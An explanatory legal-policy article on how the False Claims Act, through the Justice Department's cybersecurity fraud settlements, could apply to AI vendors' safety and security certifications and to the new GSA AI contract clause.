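# The False Claims Act and AI Vendors' Safety and Security Certifications

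## How the False Claims Act works and why it might reach AI vendors

The False Claims Act (FCA), which Congress first passed during the Civil War, makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. According to the Justice Department's *The False Claims Act*, both the department and private citizens acting on the government's behalf can sue under it. Most of the money recovered under the Act comes from health care, and much of the rest from government purchasing. Since October 2021 the department has also used the Act against contractors that misstated their cybersecurity, and some lawyers now expect suits against companies that sell artificial intelligence to federal agencies. Those companies publish a good deal about how they test their models and what they do to prevent harm. Whether they could be liable under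 the FCA if those statements are false depends on the Act's wording.

### From army contractors to whistleblowers

Congressional hearings in 1862 and 1863 produced more than 3,000 pages of testimony alleging waste and fraud in government contracts (Thomas, Bowman and Sosebee, *The Federal Lawyer*, 2016). Congress responded with the Act of March 2, 1863. A civilian who defrauded the government faced prison or a fine and also owed double the loss plus $2,000. Any person could bring the civil suit in the government's name and keep half of the recovery. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself, and they call the person who brings it a relator. The bill's sponsor, Senator Howard, expected relators to be conspirators who betrayed their partners, and he called the method "setting a rogue to catch a rogue" (speech reprinted in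 Congressional Research Service, *Qui Tam*, 2021).

By the 1940s some relators were basing their suits on the government's own indictments. Attorney General Biddle asked Congress in 1942 to abolish private suits. Congress kept them, but in 1943 it barred any suit that rested on information the government already had, and it cut the reward.

Congress revived the Act in 1986, during a run of scandals in defence purchasing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The False Claims Reform Act of 1985* (1986) cites testimony that 45 of the 100 largest defence contractors were under investigation for multiple fraud offences. The Justice Department's Civil Division received 2,850 fraud referrals in fiscal 1984 but filed only 21 complaints. The committee also heard why insiders kept quiet. Robert Wityczak, who had worked at Rockwell International, testified that after he refused to put false hours on his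 time cards, the company gradually took away his work and had him sweep floors and make coffee.

Congress therefore raised the damages from double to triple, increased the relator's maximum share and gave employees a right to sue over retaliation. It also specified that the government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. In 2009 Congress removed wording that some courts had read as limiting the Act to claims handed to a federal official. This change matters to anyone who sells through a middleman.

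### What the Act forbids

The U.S. Code's *False claims* section, 31 U.S.C. 3729, lists seven kinds of misconduct. Three of them bear on companies that sell software or AI services:

- Presenting a false claim, or causing someone else to present one. A contractor that bills for work it never did falls under this provision.
- Making or using a false record or statement that is material to a false claim. A supplier that forges a test certificate can be liable here even if another company sends the bill.
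- Concealing or improperly avoiding an obligation to pay the government, which lawyers call a reverse false claim. The Act counts the keeping of an overpayment as such an obligation, so a company that notices a double payment and hides it is at risk.

In a typical false-claim case, the plaintiff must prove four elements: a claim, falsity, scienter and materiality. Courts divide the list in different ways, and some add causation. The elements are easiest to see in a simple contract, such as one with a firm hired to clean a federal courthouse every weeknight.

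A claim is a request for federal money, such as the firm's monthly invoice. The request can go to a federal office, or to a contractor or grant recipient if the money serves a government purpose and the government supplies or will reimburse any portion of it. The Supreme Court applied that rule in February 2025 to a fund that subsidises internet service for schools. A private non-profit company runs the fund, and telecommunications carriers pay for nearly all of it, but about $100 million had come through the Treasury. The justices unanimously found that this was enough to make reimbursement requests to the fund "claims", according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rules E-Rate Reimbursement Requests Are “Claims”* (2025).

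Falsity means that the claim, or a statement supporting it, is untrue or misleading. The cleaning firm's claim is false if it bills for twenty-two nights when its crew came on fifteen. It may also be false if the crew came every night but the firm skipped the background checks its contract requires and sent an invoice that describes the service without mentioning this. A contractor that states it has met a requirement makes an express certification. If it asks for payment while leaving out a breach it knows about, courts may find an implied certification. In 2016, the Supreme Court accepted implied certification where the omission makes what the contractor did say about its goods or services a misleading half-truth (Willamette Law Online's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) summarizes the holding).

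The Act requires scienter, meaning that the firm knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. A manager who signs the invoice after seeing the blank time sheets has scienter, but a clerk who types 22 instead of 21 by mistake does not. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court held that scienter depends on what the defendant itself believed. This clearly matters for a company whose engineers write down their doubts, because those records can show what the company believed.

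A falsehood is material if it could influence the government's decision to pay. The seven missing nights would matter to the courthouse's decision, but it would probably pay in full if the firm had promised one brand of floor polish and used another just as good.

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, a penalty for each violation, and the costs of the suit.

### From sealed complaint to settlement

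The Justice Department can open a case on its own. When a relator starts one, it usually runs as follows.

1. The relator files a complaint in federal court under seal, so that neither the public nor the defendant sees it, and gives the government a written account of substantially all the material evidence.
2. The department investigates. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and the court can extend it for good cause.
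3. The department decides whether to intervene, that is, to take over the suit. If it declines, the relator may carry on alone.
4. The court unseals the complaint and orders the relator or the government to serve it on the defendant, who has 20 days before an answer falls due. The two sides then litigate as in other civil cases.
5. The case ends in a settlement, a judgment or a dismissal. The government can settle over the relator's objection if the court finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable.

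A Florida district judge held that private suits under the False Claims Act violate the Constitution, but a federal appeals court vacated that ruling on September 1, 2026, according to the law firm Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026).

False Claims Act settlements and judgments came to more than $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, the highest annual total in the Act's history, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Relators filed a record 1,297 suits that year, and the government opened 401 investigations. Some of the money has not been paid, because the total includes judgments still on appeal, among them one of $1.6 billion against Janssen Pharmaceuticals, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. More than $5.7 billion of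 the total concerned health care. The year's nine cybersecurity settlements, the nearest precedent for AI, brought in about $52 million, less than one per cent of the total.

### Why lawyers expect AI cases

Federal spending on AI is close to $10 billion, according to O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026). The law firm argues that a vendor's statements to an agency about a system's capabilities, accuracy or limitations could be the basis for a claim, whether made while competing for the contract or in later certifications. Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, likewise expect most cases to involve misrepresented capabilities, and they add concealed bias and poor data security as other possible grounds. O'Melveny defends companies in such cases, while Fina and Suzor write with relators' lawyers in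 mind. Both groups stand to gain work if the prediction comes true, which is a reason to treat it as informed speculation.

The Justice Department's current practice supports applying the False Claims Act to AI vendors' certifications. The department now looks at what contractors certify as well as what they bill, according to K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026), and its recent targets include statements about quality control, testing and product specifications. In 1986 the Senate Judiciary Committee had already given the example of a defence contractor that certifies the quality of a part it never tested. Even if the part has no apparent defect, the committee wrote, the false certificate undermines the quality rules on which the government relies. The example would change little if the untested product were a language model.

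Federal News Network's 2026 headline, *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands*, also raises doubts about what an AI company told its federal customers, in this case about a product meant to predict global events. That dispute is about whether the product works, but AI developers also make several kinds of statements about safety.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It typically names capabilities that would worry the company, such as real help in building a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. A system card is a report on one model, usually issued at release, that covers the tests the developer ran, the limits it found and the safeguards it added.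 Developers also publish individual test results, from their own staff or from outside evaluators. They make security claims about how they protect customers' data and the model itself from theft. After something goes wrong, they sometimes publish an incident report explaining the cause and the fix.

Developers began most of these practices voluntarily. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* complains that nothing compels a company to follow the framework it has published. A 2025 California law does require the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But that duty to the state does not turn a framework into a request for federal money, and the FCA does not apply without such a request.

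The Act also differs from a safety law because it punishes false claims rather than dangerous products. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* observes that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal. The FCA does not make them illegal, so a vendor that sells an agency a dangerous model has made no false claim if it describes the danger accurately. But a vendor that falsely reports running a test the agency paid for may have made one, even if the model is harmless.

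### When a public statement meets a payment

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that outside experts tested its model's ability to assist cyberattacks, when no such test took place. If the company only posts the card on its website and sells to consumers, the FCA does not apply, because nobody has asked the government for money. Other laws may still apply. O'Melveny notes that the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have already acted against companies for unfounded claims about AI.

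If an agency's contract requires the test, the vendor is billing the federal government without having met a requirement of the contract. The plaintiff can then argue about what the vendor knew and whether the agency cared. The result could be similar if the contract doesn't mention the test but the vendor attached the card to its bid. Under the theory of fraudulent inducement, a lie told to win a contract makes the later invoices false.

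A developer may be liable under the False Claims Act even if it never deals with the government directly. If it sells a model to a defence contractor, and the contractor bills the Pentagon, the developer may have caused the contractor to submit a false claim. The law firm O'Melveny sees that risk for vendors that know government requirements apply to their products.

In the hardest case, which is probably also a common one, an agency official reads a system card that contains a false statement, finds it reassuring and buys an ordinary commercial subscription. The vendor bills the agency, so there is a claim. But the contract does not mention the card, the vendor never submitted it, and the official may have wanted the product for other reasons. Much therefore depends on what agencies write into their contracts and what vendors put in their bids.

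## The Justice Department's cybersecurity cases

The nearest precedents for AI are cybersecurity cases in which companies told federal customers how carefully they had built or guarded a system, and the customers mostly took their word for it. In one of the earliest, Cisco Systems paid $8.6 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had sold the government surveillance-camera software that intruders could access and manipulate, according to Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. The Justice Department had no programme for such cases until 2021.

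### The 2021 initiative and its growth

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative on October 6, 2021. She had ordered a review of the department's work on cyber threats that May, and the initiative was one result. It did not change the law. The Civil Division's Fraud Section was to use the existing Act against contractors and grant recipients that put federal information or systems at risk. The Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* lists three kinds of conduct, each of which the company must commit knowingly:

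- supplying deficient cybersecurity products or services
- misrepresenting its own cybersecurity practices
- breaking a duty to monitor and report incidents and breaches

AI vendors could do any of these. A developer might, for instance, sell an agency a model it knows is flawed, or fail to report an incident as its contract requires. Monaco emphasised failures to report, saying that companies had kept quiet about breaches because they wrongly thought it less risky than reporting them. The settlements that followed have mostly concerned the other two kinds of conduct.

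Under President Trump, the Justice Department has moved resources away from other Biden-era priorities but has shown no sign of slowing its cybersecurity work, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). The department now rarely uses the initiative's name, however. *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* (Department of Justice, June 2026) does not mention the initiative and presents the department's False Claims Act work as support for a new Task Force to Eliminate Fraud. The 2021 wording still appears in places. When the department settled with Georgia Tech in September 2025, Pentagon official Stacy Bostjanick named the same three kinds of misconduct almost word for word.

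Brenna Jenny, a deputy assistant attorney general, has since told a conference of lawyers that cybersecurity fraud remains a key priority. According to the law blog Data Protection Report, she said the department wants to pursue companies whose practices do not match what they told the government, not to punish the victims of data breaches.

Settlement totals have grown quickly from a small base. The $52 million from nine settlements in fiscal 2025 was triple the fiscal 2024 total, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Data Protection Report says the department's cybersecurity resolutions had also more than tripled the year before. If that refers to money, the total rose from less than $6 million in fiscal 2023 to about $17 million in fiscal 2024. Hogan Lovells counts by calendar year and finds seven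 settlements worth nearly $50 million in 2025, and 16 worth more than $80 million since the initiative began.

There are so few cases that one large settlement can noticeably change the totals. Hill Associates, an IT contractor, paid almost $15 million in 2025, nearly a third of that year's total, to settle several kinds of claims. The department announced four more settlements between June and November 2026, worth about $20.5 million in total.

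### How defence contractors grade themselves

The standard in most of the defence cases is NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It applies to contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. It covers, for example, who can log in, how the company encrypts data and whether it records network activity. Defense Department contracts have imposed the requirements since 2017.

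A contractor usually calculates its own score, starting at 110 and subtracting points for each requirement it has not met. It subtracts five points if the gap could let an intruder exploit the network or steal defence information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be slight. A company that has failed to meet only six requirements, each worth five points, scores 80, and a company that has met none scores −203. The contractor enters the total in a Defense Department database.

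The company must also keep a system security plan, which describes where each of its systems begins and ends, which other systems each one connects to, and how the company has met the requirements. Several of the cases involve a missing plan, which an investigator can easily establish.

With this kind of self-assessment, a company can report a high score for years before anyone checks it against the company's network. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the Defense Department began phasing into contracts in November 2025, is meant to address this problem. It sorts contractors into three levels by the sensitivity of the information they handle, and it keeps the 110 requirements for those that hold controlled unclassified information. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an outside assessor. A senior company official must then affirm every year that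 the company still complies.

Hogan Lovells expects these new annual affirmations, which also cover subcontractors, to make it easier for the department to establish liability when they are false. A signed affirmation is an express certification with a name and a date. Without one, the government may have to argue that an invoice implied compliance. Because companies repeat the affirmation every year, it is also harder for them to argue in their defense that their score was accurate when they first reported it.

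### A missing test and a flawed product

The case that most resembles a rushed model release concerned a website for rent relief. In early 2021 Congress funded emergency help with housing costs for low-income households, and in May New York State hired the consulting firm Guidehouse to run its programme. Guidehouse hired a subcontractor, Nan McKay and Associates, to build the online application. The contract required security tests before the site opened to the public. *Contractors Settle Cyber Fraud Claims Alleging Ignored Security Measures* (Klein, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that those tests did not happen because Nan McKay could not get one of its testing tools to work, and a different tool that Guidehouse then tried also failed.

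The site opened anyway on June 1, 2021. Twelve hours later the state took it down because some applicants' personal information had become available through search engines. Both companies later admitted that neither had completed the required tests and that testing might have prevented the leak, according to the Department of Justice's *Consulting Companies to Pay $11.3M for Failing to Comply with Cybersecurity Requirements*. Guidehouse also admitted that it had briefly stored personal information in an outside cloud program without the state's permission. Guidehouse paid $7.6 million and Nan McKay paid $3.7 million.

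In announcing the settlements, the department faulted both firms for taking federal money for the site before a required test was done, but it did not accuse either of forging a test report. Both had tried to do the test, but that did not help them. Klein and colleagues conclude that a company must measure its liability against its contract, not against industry practice or operational need. An AI vendor whose contract requires a test before deployment could be in the same position if its evaluation software broke in launch week and it deployed and billed anyway. Guidehouse had delegated the testing and still paid twice as much as the firm it delegated to, so a contractor that resells another developer's model should not assume that skipped tests are only the developer's problem.

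Illumina's case concerned a manufactured product, which brings it closer to the way agencies buy AI models. The company makes machines that read genetic code. The government alleged that from February 2016 to September 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses, and the company agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* gives four contentions:

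- Illumina did not build security into the software's design, development, installation and later monitoring.
- It did not give proper support and resources to the people, systems and processes responsible for product security.
- It did not adequately correct design features that created weaknesses.
- It falsely represented that the software followed cybersecurity standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

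Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, filed suit in September 2023. She alleged that the company had failed to address known weaknesses that may have put patients' data at risk, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* (2025). Hogan Lovells adds that an outside party found one of the weaknesses, which the government described as "severe".

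Only the last of the four contentions, about standards, alleges a false statement in the ordinary sense. It has a firmer basis and a clearer limit than the others, since an investigator can compare the product with the published standard. The others describe poor engineering. If they were enough on their own, the Act would reach much further, because any product with a known weakness might make its vendor's invoices false. That reading would be awkward to apply to language models, which developers sell, usually with a warning, knowing that determined users can often get round the safeguards. The second contention, about resources, may still worry AI developers, because their safety frameworks often describe the teams and procedures that are supposed to catch problems. Because Illumina settled, no court had to decide which of the four contentions would have been enough.

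### Two disputed scores

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company about its cybersecurity practices.

The company admitted these facts when it settled for $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It also admitted that it had not fully implemented the NIST requirements until February 2023, and that it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it reported its score. For more than four years, MORSECORP used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host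 met the Pentagon's security and incident-reporting requirements.

The company's conduct in the eleven months after the consultant's warning is the most damaging part of the case. A company can overrate itself by mistake in a first assessment, although 246 points is a large error. Once an expert has told it the lower figure, it can no longer explain the higher one as a mistake. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it told an agency that its model refused 95 per cent of dangerous requests and an outside evaluator then found that the model refused far fewer. The developer may have believed the first number when it reported it, but it would find it much harder to explain why it kept sending invoices without correcting that number.

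The dispute with Georgia Tech was about which system a cybersecurity score describes. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation signs government contracts for research done at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The contracts at issue, from the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, paid for cyber defence work at the university's Astrolavos Lab. The government alleged that the lab had no system security plan until at least February 2020, and that the university failed to install, update or run antivirus tools on the lab's computers and networks until December 2021.

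In December 2020, Georgia Tech reported a score of 98, supposedly for its whole campus. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that the score was false because Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system and had based the score on a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment, so it applied to none of the real systems that would handle protected defence information. The government also alleged that contractors had to submit a score to win the contracts, which makes this partly a case of fraudulent inducement.

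Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, brought the suit. The government took over some of their allegations and filed its own complaint in August 2024. According to Hogan Lovells, this was still the only cybersecurity case in which it had done so since the initiative began, as of early 2026. Georgia Tech moved to dismiss, challenging the government's theories of falsity and materiality. The two sides settled in September 2025, so the court never ruled on those theories.

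AI testing raises the same question about which system a result describes. Developers often test several versions of a model before release, and the version a customer uses may have different instructions, filters or access to tools. A vendor that reports results from one version and delivers another may have given an accurate number for a system the customer did not receive. Under the government's reasoning in the Georgia Tech case, that number would be false. The vendor would probably reply, as the university did, that the number was neither false nor important to the purchase.

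### The wider run of settlements

The cases of 2026 have mostly followed the defence pattern. LOGZONE, a small contractor in Alabama, paid $507,144 after Pentagon assessors scored it at −170. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2.04 million over a single network that allegedly did not meet NIST requirements from April 2020 to December 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

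Two larger settlements came in November. ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that their parent company, Ingersoll Rand, said it learned of the problem after buying ILC Dover in June 2024, had fixed it by that October and was settling without admitting liability. Johnson Controls, which supplies heating and cooling systems for buildings, and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million. The government alleged that the company knew too little about its information systems to control who could access protected data, according to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026).

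A company can inherit this kind of liability. Raytheon and Nightwing agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations involving 29 defence contracts and subcontracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Nightwing acquired the business in 2024, after the alleged conduct had ended, according to Claims Journal's *Raytheon to Pay $8.4M for Non-Compliance with Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025). Investors can be liable too. The private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners and the Air Force contractor Aero Turbine jointly settled for $1.75 million, and the government gave both companies credit for cooperating, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

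Suppliers further down the chain have also paid settlements. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining business, sold parts to the Pentagon's prime contractors and allegedly failed to protect some of the drawings for those parts. The government's theory was that the company had caused false claims to be submitted, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*.

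The table lists the main settlements. According to the department, each company with a duty shown in the third column had agreed to that duty and then billed the government without meeting it.

| Date | Company and amount | What it stated or had to do | What was true, as alleged or admitted | Who started the case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cisco, $8.6 million | Sold video surveillance software to the government | Alleged: intruders could enter and manipulate it | Whistleblower | Constantine Cannon |
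| May 2024 | Guidehouse, $7.6 million; Nan McKay, $3.7 million | Duty to test a website before launch | Admitted: neither completed the tests | Firm owned by a former Guidehouse employee | Department of Justice |
| March 2025 | MORSECORP, $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104 | Admitted: a consultant put the score at −142 | Whistleblower | Department of Justice |
| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing, $8.4 million | Duty to meet security requirements in 29 contracts and subcontracts | Alleged: Raytheon did not meet them | Former director of engineering | Alston & Bird |
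| July 2025 | Illumina, $9.8 million | Stated that its software followed ISO and NIST standards | Alleged: it did not, and design flaws remained | Former director for platform management | Department of Justice |
| 2025 | Aero Turbine and Gallant, $1.75 million | Duty to meet security requirements in an Air Force contract | Alleged: they knowingly failed to comply | The companies disclosed it | Department of Justice |
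| September 2025 | Georgia Tech Research Corporation, $875,000 | Reported a campus-wide score of 98 | Alleged: the score described a "fictitious" environment | Two former members of the cybersecurity team | Department of Justice |
| June 2026 | LOGZONE, $507,144 | Duty to meet NIST SP 800-171 in two Navy contracts | Alleged: important controls were missing, and assessors scored it at −170 | Government assessment | Department of Justice |
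| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace, $2.04 million | Duty to meet NIST SP 800-171 | Alleged: one network fell short | Former employee | Department of Justice |
| November 2026 | ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, $13 million | Duty to meet security requirements in Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts | Alleged: sensitive data sat in a cloud service without proper safeguards, and security plans were missing or out of date | Former director of cybersecurity | Starks |
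| November 2026 | Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries, $5 million | Duty to protect government information under contracts with four agencies | Alleged: poor control of access and inadequate security plans | Two whistleblowers, one a former employee | AiSeek |

### What the cases have in common

The government brings cybersecurity cases without waiting for a breach. Of the four cases described in detail above, only the one over the New York website involved a known leak. In Illumina's settlement agreement, the government contended that the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". On this reasoning, an agency that pays for a secure product and receives an insecure one has not received everything it paid for. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* points out that the lack of a breach should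 still affect whether the government can prove damages, and how large they are. By the same reasoning, a suit over a false statement about an AI product's safety would not have to follow an accident.

An investigator can also check most of the alleged falsehoods, such as whether a company had a written security plan, whether anyone ran a test before launch, or whether a contractor's reported score matched an assessor's. The allegations against Illumina are the main exception, because lawyers can argue at length about whether a security programme was "adequate". AI vendors make both kinds of statement. A claim to have run a named test on a named model before a certain date resembles the scores and plans in the defence cases. A claim that a model is safe, or that the company takes misuse seriously, is much harder for a plaintiff to prove false.

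The government wrote the requirements and the scoring method for the defence scores, so two assessors who look at the same network should reach similar totals. AI test results often lack this advantage as well, because developers choose many of their own tests and set their own pass marks. The parties might have to argue about what a correct result would have been before a plaintiff could show that a developer's result was false.

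Whistleblowers started nine of the eleven cases in the table. Several had held jobs that let them see where the systems differed from the paperwork, including ILC's former director of cybersecurity and the two members of Georgia Tech's security team. In the other two cases, someone else had access to the systems. Government assessors examined LOGZONE's controls, and Aero Turbine and Gallant came forward themselves. In an earlier case, from 2023, Verizon also found and disclosed weaknesses in a service it had built for the government.

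The cases are also slow. Lenore's suit against Illumina took nearly two years to settle, and the Georgia Tech suit, filed in 2022, took about three. Such suits begin under seal, so a whistleblower could have sued an AI vendor in 2025 without the public knowing by the end of 2026. The absence of a public example is therefore weak evidence that nobody has sued.

### What the settlements leave undecided

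Every case in the table ended in a settlement, so no judge ruled on whether the claims were false or whether the falsehood was material, and other courts do not have to follow the outcomes. In announcing the Illumina, Georgia Tech and LOGZONE settlements, the department noted that the claims were allegations only and that there had been no determination of liability. Guidehouse, Nan McKay and MORSECORP did admit facts, but an admission that a score was wrong does not establish that the wrong score made each later invoice a false claim.

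Payment also does not show that a company would have lost. A defendant that fights the case risks triple damages, years of litigation and a dispute with a customer it probably wants to keep. Health Net Federal Services, which ran a health benefits programme for the military, paid more than $11 million while denying the government's allegations that it had failed to scan its systems for weaknesses promptly and had ignored warnings. It also denied that any data had been lost.

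The size of a settlement is also hard to interpret. Settlements have ranged from $294,000 to nearly $15 million, often a small fraction of the value of the contracts. Hogan Lovells, which advises companies on such cases, interprets the low settlement in the Georgia Tech case as a sign that the government accepted it had received something of value. Doubts about proof or a wish to end the case could also lead to a low settlement.

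The settlements are also a selected group, since they include only cases that the department considered worth negotiating and in which the company saw enough risk to pay. Suits that the department declined, or that whistleblowers dropped, attract far less attention. Sixteen settlements in a little over four years are therefore evidence of what the department is willing to pursue, but not of how often such suits succeed.

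Materiality is the largest gap. Hogan Lovells observes that the department has used the Act to enforce cybersecurity requirements even when the contracting agencies themselves did not. A defendant could argue that a requirement mattered little to an agency that never enforced it. Georgia Tech's motion might have produced a ruling on that kind of argument. Few other cybersecurity cases have come as close. One exception is the case against the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, which a whistleblower litigated before the company agreed to pay $9 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*.

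The contractor's promises were also clear in the defence cases, because the Pentagon had written the NIST requirements into its contracts. The parties could argue about compliance without first arguing about whether the duty existed.

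## What AI vendors must now tell federal buyers

In most of the defence cases, the government could point to 110 written requirements and a score the contractor had reported. Federal AI contracts have had comparable standard terms only since the autumn of 2026, and those terms cover much less than the large developers' own safety documents. Vendors must now tell agencies about breaches involving government data, their efforts to keep a model's answers accurate, and changes that weaken its safeguards. The main federal purchasing rules do not require vendors to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, or to follow their own safety frameworks. Vendors may still make statements to the government on those subjects, because agencies must request documents that often discuss them.

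### When the GSA AI clause applies

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing programs that the whole government uses. At the end of September 2026, it issued clause 552.239-7001 as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

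According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), a chatbot, an agentic system or a similar product in which the LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause is automatically removed from the contract if the contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems. Its promises therefore bind a company that sells the agency a chatbot, but not a consultancy that uses one to draft its reports.

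Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. AI companies usually sell on standard terms that disclaim responsibility for what a model produces, so without this rule a vendor could argue that those terms had cancelled the duty.

The clause may not yet be in contracts under GSA's large Multiple Award Schedule program, in which vendors agree terms with GSA in advance and other agencies then place orders. GSA changes those contracts through periodic updates called refreshes. It planned to add the AI clause in Refresh 31 but delayed it after industry objected, and Refresh 32, issued on June 4, also left it out, according to Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026). In September, GSA postponed Refresh 33 to October, according to iQuasar's *GSA Just Dropped the Refresh 33 Advanced Notice* (2026). GSA then scheduled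 the clause for Refresh 34 on November 6, but it is unclear whether it kept to that date. Anyone considering a suit over a schedule order would first have to check whether the particular contract contains the clause.

### Notices, attestations and tests

A contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. If a vendor discovers, for example, that it still holds data it should have deleted, reporting the violation lets the agency decide what to do. If the vendor instead says nothing and sends its next invoice, the government could argue that the invoice was an implied certification of compliance. The vendor would also have missed a reporting deadline, the kind of failure that the Justice Department's 2021 initiative named as a target. However, the vendor must first judge whether a violation is material, and it may honestly decide that a small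 one is not.

A second deadline gives the contractor seven calendar days to tell the government of a material change to the model that materially increases biased output, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less capable or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found, according to Zava's blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). This duty comes closer than any other in the clause to AI safety as developers' own frameworks use the term.

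The seven-day notice duty has two gaps. First, the period runs from the date when the contractor identifies the change, so it may never begin for a vendor that never measures its guardrails, although the FCA treats deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. Second, the duty covers only changes. A vendor must report an update that makes its model easier to talk into writing malicious code. But if an outside researcher shows that the model has had this weakness since the day of the sale, the vendor probably owes no notice under this wording, because it has changed nothing. Most of the weaknesses that the government alleged in Illumina's machines had likewise existed since the sale.

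Vendors must also give the government information when they retire a model. Before replacing one, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and the new model, with documentation, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data, including any model weights it has fine-tuned on that data, and document the deletion in writing. A deletion record is a factual statement, like the security plans and scores in the defence cases.

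For systems that act on a user's behalf, the contractor must supply a summary of the intermediate steps the system recorded, such as which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. Zava quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". With that sentence in the contract, a plaintiff could hardly complain that the summary failed to show why a model did something, but the sentence would not protect a vendor that edited the log.

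The clause also applies to companies that have no contract with the government. The prime contractor must pass the terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. It must use its best efforts to vet them, and it shows its own compliance partly through their attestations. An attestation is an express certification, much like the affirmation that defence contractors now sign every year. If a subcontractor attests falsely and the prime contractor relies on the attestation when it bills the government, the subcontractor may have made a false record in support of another company's claim.

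Not every developer will have to attest. GSA's June draft tied the duties to a company's role in the supply chain, but the final clause passes them only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this change. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote in a comment that Will quotes. The change makes sense for a clause about safeguarding data, but it is awkward for safety. If an integrator licenses a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data, so the company that knows most about what the model can do could fall outside the clause.

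The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions, and to admit uncertainty. Wrong answers, even many of them, do not breach that duty if the vendor made reasonable efforts to prevent them. An agency can also ask for documentation and testing methods that relate to the administration's "unbiased AI principles", a term that otherwise mostly disappeared from the final text, as Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the accuracy duty broadly. The duty's vagueness also makes it a poor basis for a fraud case, since a court would need some fixed idea of what a reasonable effort was. The documents that a vendor hands over to show its efforts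 are more promising evidence, because they might list tests, dates and results that an investigator can check.

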